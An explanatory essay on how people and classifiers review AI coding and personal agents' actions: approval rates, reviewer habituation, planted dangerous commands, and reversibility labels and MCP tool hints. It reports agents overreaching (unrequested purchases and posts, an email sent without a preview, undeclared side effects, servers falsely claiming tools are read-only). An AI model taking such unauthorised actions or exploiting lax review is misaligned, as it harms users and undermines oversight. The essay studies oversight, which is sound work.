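In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a classifier, which is an AI model, judges each proposed action and handles most approvals in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

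A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3% of the proposed actions deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97%. Anthropic therefore compares the approval rate for actions with how users respond to the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they evidently don't approve everything. But the two rates don't measure the same kind of care, because a plan describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and rejecting one is a normal way to steer the agent.

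The comparison also fits poorly with the idea that reversibility determines how often people refuse. Developers refuse plans far more often than individual commands, even though some commands have permanent effects, while approving a plan does not delete or send anything by itself and the developer can still stop the agent later.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Someone who sets such a rule is approving a whole class of future actions at once, and can't know how reversible each will be.

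Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, which suggests that reviewers may rarely see an irreversible action. In 50 calls drawn at random from that sample, the chance of finding at least one would be about a third. Irreversible actions are probably more common among the calls that prompt for approval, though, because those are not a random sample. Claude Code, for instance, doesn't ask before reading a file in the project.

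The estimate has other limits as a guide to coding. Software engineering made up only about half of the sample, and tasks with many repeated file edits count for more than tasks that need a few calls. Judging calls one at a time also misses series of edits that are easy to undo individually but hard to undo together. An irreversible action may also be the right one. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which somebody usually wanted to send.

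Anthropic uses reversibility to decide which actions auto mode should check. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control. The classifier concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The tool's designers are applying Bezos's argument about one-way and two-way doors, instead of leaving each user to apply it at each prompt.

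### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then tested its classifier on the same commands. The table combines the published counts.

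| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the bad actions, compared with 89% for the classifier. Adding human review to the classifier also seems to help little. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 bad commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

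Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. In the first section's example, where an unnoticed bad action costs $5,000 and 2% of actions are bad, a check with a 17% detection rate is worth $17 if the action can't be undone. With a 5% detection rate it is worth $5, which is what the example assumed a check costs. If undo succeeds 95% of the time, those values fall to about $1 and 30 cents. A tired reviewer's check may therefore not be worth making if the action is easy to undo, and is barely worth making if it is permanent.

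The experiment can't show how much of this poor detection came from testers believing they could undo the damage, because it did not vary whether they were told they could restore the environment. The testers may well have assumed that nothing they approved could do lasting harm, since the project wasn't theirs and existed only for the study. If so, approving quickly was reasonable, and the 13.6% understates how often developers would catch a dangerous command on their own computers.

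That assumption could have lowered detection throughout, but it doesn't readily explain the decline unless testers became surer of it over time. Habituation or fatigue would explain the decline without any change in what they believed about undo. Anthropic also does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster clickers to begin with.

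A harmless setting doesn't always produce such low rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and supervising was their whole job. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered, but low stakes alone probably don't explain the 13.6% rate.

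Anthropic was also comparing its own product with manual review, which the product was about to replace as the default. It did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment compares only one kind of error. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Such cases are harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully approves every action is arguably worse off switching to auto mode, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

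Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from a fully reversible local action to irreversible harm across a company. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have reserved manual approval for their riskiest work.

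### Habituation without a change in undo

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how repetition affects reviews of finished code. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

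Undoing an accepted change presumably got no easier during those seven months. If reviewers did relax, repetition was enough to bring it about.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less, especially those whose approval rates rose most. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so comments could fall as approval rose even without habituation. Planting an error, as in Anthropic's experiment, avoids this problem because the researcher knows that the action should be refused.

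### What developers say they check

Developers' accounts suggest that they distinguish between actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing to allow actions in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
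| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less willing to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

These answers are consistent with people taking more care with actions that are hard to reverse, since deleting a file may be permanent and reading it doesn't change it. But deletion also tends to do more damage than reading, and a controlled environment limits how far damage can spread as well as making it easier to repair. Like the earlier study of job choice, the survey can't separate reversibility from importance.

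The interviews provide slightly more direct evidence. One practitioner relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable, but still questioned requests to delete files and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. This person read and approved requests one by one and found it exhausting.

Three others said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment such as a sandbox, which restricts the files and services it can reach. This resembles risk compensation, and may be sensible if the worst outcome is less severe. However, a sandbox doesn't undo the agent's changes, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent inside one can still delete any project file it has permission to change.

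These findings are all self-reported, and people may overstate their care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% detection rate, even allowing for the different participants and the artificial setting. Some of the gap may come from people who read a command but don't understand what it will do. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be rolled back, but they did not test such a prompt.

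A larger survey found a less consistent pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%), which fits the idea that people take more care with actions they can't undo. It was highest for using the internet or outside services (36%), although data that leaves the computer can't be recalled either. Many of these requests only fetch a web page, so developers may have been thinking of harmless cases.

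More developers in this survey had also stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Similarly, people using Claude Code often reject plans but seldom refuse commands. This may simply be because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt something destructive.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 19% mentioned reversibility, such as checkpoints or the ability to roll back changes, and 66% mentioned reliability. The developers who asked for reversibility were in effect offering to supervise agents less if changes were easier to undo, though their survey answers don't show that they would do so.

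Responsibility seems to have the opposite effect. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed what 448 developers at Microsoft wrote about where they did and did not want AI involved. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to want AI to act on their behalf. This agrees with Huffman's finding that accountability makes people value being correct whether or not they can reverse the decision. The study covers the limits developers would like to set, which they may not keep to after dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

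### Whether developers check afterwards instead

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers make up for approving actions without close review by carefully reviewing the resulting code. If they did, light approval would matter less, and careful code reviewers might be more likely to approve actions this way. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

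Reviewing the code would not be a full substitute. It can reveal a badly written function, but a command that deletes a database or copies a password may leave no trace in the code. A record of the agent's actions would help, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited those actions.

People miss many errors in an agent's work even when they can examine everything it has produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could freely read, run, test and change the code before handing it in.

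Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the error. Everything was reversible until they handed in the work, but in the cases they missed, they failed to see that there was anything to correct.

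Two other tasks contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, so the researchers could test whether an obvious failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group contained only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that repairing an agent's mistake may sharpen a developer's attention only briefly, and most of the actions that follow will probably give no further reason to stay alert.

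## People who let an agent send email, spend money and delete files

A developer can usually restore a file that a coding agent has changed. People who let an agent handle their email and money have fewer ways to undo its actions, because nothing like version control exists for a message to a professor or a call to an airport. Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked at when people want a say in such actions and what they do when they get one.

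### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's computer. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales. The table shows their average ratings and the researchers' label for each task.

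| Task | Label | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
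| Check which file to submit for a grade | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted to be asked first far more than for any other task. The file check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of an assignment, but the students rated it much like the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to be asked. They think the students probably wanted to be asked about the email because it both reached another person and couldn't be unsent.

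### Whether irreversibility explains the reaction

The study also labels the file check irreversible, which is a problem for this explanation. The label fits handing in the wrong assignment, but the agent only named a file, and the student could check the answer before using it. If the label is right, irreversibility alone did not make students want to be asked. But the label seems more likely to be wrong, in which case the file check was advice that the student could ignore, and the study doesn't show how people react when an agent takes a high-stakes action.

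That leaves the comparison resting on a single email, which differed from the other tasks in several ways. OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the students first. All 20 mentioned this when they described what had been confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview. They may have been reacting more to the lack of a preview than to the fact that the email couldn't be unsent, and Pochampally and colleagues accept that the students were partly reacting to the agent's design. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, and that alone may have made them want more say over the agent. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they had seen the agent do more than look something up.

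The schedule task offers some support for the researchers' view. The agent saved a file without mentioning it, and eight students were surprised to find it. The file was easy to delete and nobody else could see it, and students' average rating for wanting to be asked was only 2.55. Acting without asking therefore doesn't always produce a score as high as the email's. However, students who never noticed the file had nothing to object to, and those who did seem to have minded mainly that the agent hadn't told them.

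Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning unhappiness that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if it did it well. This definition fits one student's comment badly, because the student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written. The student still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out. The student lacked a second chance to decide, and a short delay in which to cancel the email might have provided that as well as an approval prompt would.

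Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested AI models on cases that change either an action's reversibility or its visibility to others while holding the other fixed. Three computer science students also judged whether the agent should act or check first. In one pair of cases, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves a picture to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. The share of cases in which most of the students would let the agent act fell by 10 percentage points when the action was made irreversible, but did not change when it was made visible to others.

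Both results are weak evidence. With ten usable pairs, 10 points is a change in one pair, and some pairs differed in more than reversibility. The visible actions evidently seemed harmless, because a majority would have let the agent take every one of them. The pairs also changed one feature at a time, so they could not test the combination of features that Pochampally and colleagues blame for the reaction to the email.

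Even if their explanation is right, it only explains when people want to be asked. The students' wish to check the result by hand was also strongest for the email, but the differences between tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Checking an email after it has been sent is not much use, which may have lowered that rating. At the end of the study, 15 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, so many wanted something to look at. No one knows whether they would have looked, because OpenClaw never showed them a prompt. Similarly, Huffman's business students in the 1970s said that permanent decisions deserved more work but didn't have to do any.

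### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan had 113 people, none of whom worked in the software industry, answer prompts while supervising a scripted assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel plans. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went further than anyone had asked.

One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight of the required actions and left the other ten actions, including all seven excess ones, for the participant to decide. The last 35 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

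People who set their own rules had the weakest protection, blocking 39.6% of the excess actions, compared with 53.9% under automatic review and 59.6% when people decided on every action. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from deciding on every action was still statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review was not. Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the pattern was much the same without them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

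People put off most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced prompts for 199 excess actions, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 excess actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The downside of this was clearest in the rules on private information. None of the assigned tasks involved reading private information, so "never" would have blocked only two excess actions. Only ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

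For other kinds of action, "never" rules blocked 11 excess actions, but also 11 that the tasks required. The rule on deletion, for example, covered both moving a promotional email to the trash and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. A rule based on how easily a deletion can be undone could have allowed the first and blocked the second.

People who had set rules allowed 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything, and it is not clear why. Selection could explain part of the gap, since anyone strict enough to choose "never" did not see those prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because the rules group also blocked fewer actions overall, even counting automatic blocks. Writing rules may have made people feel that the main risks were already under control, which would be a form of risk compensation. However, they did not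 report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups, who also gave high ratings.

Seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. Under automatic review, seven of the ten prompts were for excess actions, and participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They still approved 46% of the excess actions. This does not support Shi and DiFranzo's proposal to save people's attention for the actions that matter, though a session of 18 prompts may be too short for habituation to make much difference.

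### Whether people refused what was hard to undo

Yan's results for each excess action allow a rough test of whether people were more careful with permanent ones. Yan did not rate the actions for reversibility, so the second column of the table is a judgement based on their descriptions. The other columns show how often people in each group approved the action when a prompt asked about it.

| Excess action | Can it be undone? | Decided on every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
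|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | No, but it does little harm | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | If the seller gives refunds | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | If the seller gives refunds | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | No | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | No | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | Only if another copy exists | 35% | 36% | 59% |
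| Post publicly that the user is travelling | Only until somebody reads it | 21% | 30% | 48% |

In the group that decided on every action, 12 of 34 people allowed the permanent deletion, 12 allowed the insurance and 11 allowed the lounge pass. If approval depended mainly on reversibility, more of them should have allowed the purchases than the deletion. In the other two groups, people did allow the deletion less often than either purchase, by between 2 and 14 percentage points. But there was only one deletion, so this difference may have more to do with the timesheet than with permanence.

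The call and the public post both reach other people and can't be fully taken back, yet in every group the call had the highest approval rate and the post had the lowest. Irreversibility and visibility alone therefore can't explain these refusals. The action's consequences seem to matter more. A call to confirm a flight is permanent but harmless, while strangers may learn from a post about a trip that a home is empty.

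These data can't show whether reversibility made a difference. The seven actions also differ in price, privacy and usefulness, and only the description of the deletion mentioned permanence, so people may not have known whether the insurance was refundable. A proper test would offer some people a refundable lounge pass and others a non-refundable one at the same price, and compare how often each group approved it and how long they took.

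### Wanting to be asked and examining the request

Other studies have found that people like to be asked. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps instead of only at the end, and doing so made participants about 14% faster. Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted a prompt each time, 33.6% said they skimmed permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

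People who want an agent to ask before it acts want to keep the power to refuse. Yet they may seldom check its requests for anything that could change their answer, such as who will receive the email or whether another copy of the file exists. Anthropic's 1,053 testers each had the chance to refuse a dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they have checked, what they actually do to check, and whether they fix the error. The students' wish for a prompt is none of these, because it concerns whether they get the opportunity to check. Yan's blocking rate is closer to whether people fix the error, but an action that nobody requested is not always a bad one. Someone who allows the call to the airport may have examined the request properly and decided it was a good idea.

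One of Yan's results avoids part of this problem. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle actions like these. In the rules group, 56 of the excess actions that produced a prompt were ones the person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, such as a price of only $12. Others may have stopped paying attention. The average of about nine seconds per prompt is enough time to read a short description but not to investigate much. Yan did not ask people for their reasons.

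People can also fail to examine an action because the prompt shows them too little of it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has filled with raw invoice data. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot spot the problem.

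Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the bad requests and took a median of 16 seconds. A second group also saw the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5% in 39 seconds. A third group had the same facts, with the combined effect of the steps spelled out in a sentence or two, and approved 24.2% in 33 seconds. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance. The third group also approved fewer legitimate requests than the first, 85.8% compared with 91.7%, so some of the drop in bad approvals may have been general caution.

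All these volunteers were equally able to refuse, but those shown the least detailed prompt approved more than twice as many bad requests as those shown the most detailed one. If the same holds elsewhere, some of the approvals in Yan's study and in Anthropic's may be due as much to information missing from the screen as to a lack of care. A reviewer who wants to know whether an action is permanent has the same problem when the prompt leaves that out.

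Supervision can still help when people have only a partial view. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Someone watching an agent book a hotel might stop it from adding an unwanted extra but miss a refundable room further down the page.

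## How often a "reversible" label is right

A reversibility label is a statement, shown to the reviewer or stored with the tool, of whether an action can be undone. It would spare reviewers from guessing, but whether they can safely check less because of it depends on how accurate it is. In the first section's example, if undo succeeds 95% of the time when the label is right and never when it is wrong, skipping the check is worthwhile only if the label is right at least about 96% of the time.

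Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of "reversible" labels against a reliable standard. The closest attempt is the November 2026 study by Waghmare and Sufi, who compiled a registry of draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use and compared it with two other sets of judgments.

### Five classes of action

The registry sorts tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy for when the agent should ask.

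| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| Compensable | A further step, at a limited and known cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
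| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

The restorable class matters most for lighter checking because it lets an agent change something without asking. To belong to it, an action must meet all three conditions from the first section (a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it unaided, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change). If an agent changes who may open a folder, for example, a log may record the old settings in full, but the change isn't restorable if only an administrator can put them back.

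An action doesn't count as restorable if undoing it leaves anything behind, even something harmless. In one database test, the agent created a table that numbered its own rows. Deleting that table left an empty internal table that had not been there before, so the action counts as compensable rather than restorable.

Of the 203 tools that change something, the registry classes 57% as irreversible and only 15% as restorable. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is compatible with this, because it counts calls, while the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and rates it by the most serious thing it can do.

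Because so few tools are restorable, sorting them more finely may save little work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack. Their full policy, which also requires approval before an agent that has read data sends data out, would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before every change.

### Comparing the labels with tools' own hints

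Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints to it. The hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside systems, but none covers whether a change can be undone. The hint about destructive changes doesn't show this, because a deleted file may be easy to recover from the trash and a sent message may be impossible to take back even though sending it destroys nothing.

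Waghmare and Sufi therefore had to translate the hints into their classes. They classed read-only tools as having no effect and other tools that reach external systems as irreversible. Among the rest, they classed destructive tools as hard to recover and the others as restorable. They could classify 481 tools this way, and the class differed from the registry's for 118 of them. The class based on the hints was more cautious for 85 and less cautious for 33.

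The errors that matter most are those that remove an approval prompt. The hints would do this for 20 tools that need approval under the registry's classes. Fourteen of these are listed in the registry as irreversible, and ten of the 14 have hints that translate to "no effect". The hints would also require approval for 41 tools that need none under the registry's classes.

Of the 310 tools that the hints would exempt from approval, 292 are marked as read-only and only 18 as restorable. The registry would require approval for 20 of the 310, including ten of the 18 restorable tools. If the registry is right, the hints are fairly good at identifying tools that change nothing but poor at identifying changes that somebody can reverse.

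### One reviewer and a draft registry

Sufi also reviewed 150 of the tools and rated all but two, which had too little evidence. The table shows how often the hints and Sufi's ratings matched the registry's classes.

| Registry class | Hints agreed | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
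| Irreversible | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The review gave a more cautious class than the registry for 67 tools and a less cautious one for six. The overall match of 51% understates agreement because the sample included every tool in the restorable and compensable classes, which had frequent disagreements. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match to about 74%.

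Of the 31 tools the registry labelled restorable, Sufi kept that label for one and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. An agent following the registry's labels would have used the other 30 without asking, while one following Sufi's review would have asked each time or needed a budget approved in advance.

Neither set of ratings can be treated as ground truth. The registry is a draft that its makers wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi, one of those makers, approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong. It rated a browser search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option that saves the output to a file. Other errors may have survived, because approving an AI's proposals in batches is close to the kind of light checking that misses an agent's mistakes.

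Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reversible, so two careful people who know exactly what a tool does could still label it differently. For example, many changes automatically notify someone. The registry ignores these notifications when the change itself is recoverable, but a reviewer who counts them as disclosure will label many more actions irreversible.

### Missing and misleading hints

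Many tools have no hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the hints of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. About a quarter had none, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. Excluding that publisher's tools, 47% had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took a random sample of servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found no hints on 59% of 2,766 tools. Developers gave hints for either all the tools on a server or none.

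A value for the destructive hint may also be uninformative, because the hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 66% of tools had a value for the hint, but only 13% had one that applied, and 3% were marked as performing a destructive operation.

The hints that do exist may be false. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), software must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete files. Honest developers also make mistakes. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and found a mismatch in 9.93%. One type is an undeclared change, such as a file search that also opens the searched folder to every user of the computer.

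That 9.93% measures mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, not how often reversibility labels are wrong. The most common mismatch was a description that promised more than the code delivered, which may waste an agent's time but leaves nothing extra to undo. A description can also match the code and still not mention that the effect is permanent.

### When undo destroys somebody else's work

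A label can be right when the reviewer reads it and wrong an hour later. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with a small database:

1. An agent created a new table.
2. A colleague added a row to it.
3. The experimenters undid the agent's action by deleting the table.

The undo returned the database to exactly how it had looked before the agent acted, so by that test it was a complete success, but it also erased the colleague's row. When the experimenters added a safeguard that first checked for later changes, the safeguard blocked the deletion of the table. That saved the row but left the table in place, and a person would have had to decide what to do with it.

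Restoring a saved copy of a file had the same fault, as the first section noted. A more selective method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. The Git undo command went back one commit. Because a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

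In other cases, whether an action can be reversed depends on where it takes place. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Labeling "close the tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

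Trofimov and Novikov describe a further problem with compensable actions such as payments, which can usually be refunded. If the connection fails before a confirmation arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and a refund may return money that nobody paid. Calling an action "compensable" assumes that whoever undoes it knows that it happened.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to examine particular claims about recovery, so the results don't measure how often undo goes wrong in practice. But they show that the accuracy of a "reversible" label depends on things its writer can't know, such as whether a colleague will later open the same file.

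### How well people judge for themselves

Without a trustworthy label, reviewers rely on their own beliefs about what they can undo. A familiar example is deleting a sent message. For *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages* (2018), Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues had 125 people at a German university cafeteria send a message and then delete it. The researchers then showed participants the recipient's phone and asked whether the result matched their expectations.

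| App | What deleting did | Result matched expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Skype | Removed the message from both phones | 49% |
| Facebook Messenger | Removed it from the sender's phone only | 71% |
| WhatsApp | Let the sender choose between the two | 80% |

Only the difference between Skype and WhatsApp was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People answered after seeing the outcome, so some may have convinced themselves they had expected it. Others were surprised only by a notice on the phone that someone had deleted a message.

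The risky mistake for an approver is to believe an action can be undone when it can't. Only the Messenger group could make this mistake, and at least ten of its 45 people did, by expecting the message to disappear from the recipient's phone. In the other two groups, some people made the opposite mistake and were surprised that the message had disappeared. People also underestimate how recoverable their data is in other settings. *ExD* (2023), a review of research on deletion, cites a study by Murillo in which people thought data was deleted once they could no longer see it. Someone who makes this mistake may take unnecessary care over a deletion, or give away an old phone with private files still on it.

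Undo functions with the same name can differ widely in how often they work, as email recall shows. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) puts the average success rate of Outlook's older recall function at 40% to 50%, and that of its replacement at over 90%, based on use by the company's own employees. The new function can't recall messages sent outside the organisation, such as those to customers, or copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. It can also delete a message that the recipient has already read, which counts as a successful recall even though the recipient knows what the message said.

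### Confidence in backups

Backups are probably the undo option people rely on most. *Achieving Resilience* (Wunder, Wash and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,423 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among those who made backups, 84% were satisfied with their method, but about 22% said they did not make sure their backups worked.

The survey also asked people about a time they lost data. Of the 276 who had restored data from a backup, 47% had no problems. For 24% the backup was out of date or incomplete, for 16% the process failed, and 6% did not know how to use the backup. People who had trouble with a backup reported the most stress, more than those who recovered their data without one.

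These figures suggest overconfidence but do not prove it. People rated their satisfaction with their current backups, but most of the losses had happened more than three years earlier, often on devices they no longer owned. People also described the incident they remembered best, which was probably worse than average. A direct test would be to ask people how likely they are to recover a particular file and then have them try.

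Professionals may be no better at judging what can be reversed. BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low* reports that 95% of nearly 1,800 IT and security leaders surveyed by OpenText, a software company, were confident of recovering from ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays. Only 15% of those attacked had recovered all their data. The gap is partly due to wording, because a manager can be confident of getting the business running again without expecting to recover every file. The two percentages also describe different groups, since many of the confident leaders had never faced an attack.

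### Whether people allow for a doubtful label

No published experiment appears to test whether reviewers rely less on a reversibility label when they have reason to doubt it. Waghmare and Sufi state that their evidence does not show that users would approve appropriately. Researchers could test the effect of doubt by telling some reviewers that a label is right 95% of the time and others that it is right 60% of the time, then planting bad actions among those labelled reversible. If reviewers allow for the doubt, the second group should take longer and catch more of the bad actions.

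Software that reads tools' hints often makes no such allowance. By default, the standard treats a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and reach outside systems, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that programs vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. Most programs trust a server because the user chose to install it. A program may therefore trust a tool's safety hints even though the user installed the tool for its features and never saw the hints.

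People seem to correct their beliefs after a loss. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 46% of those who had lost data began making backups as a result. Someone who approves an irreversible action because of a wrong label may also correct their beliefs, but only if they trace the damage to the label.

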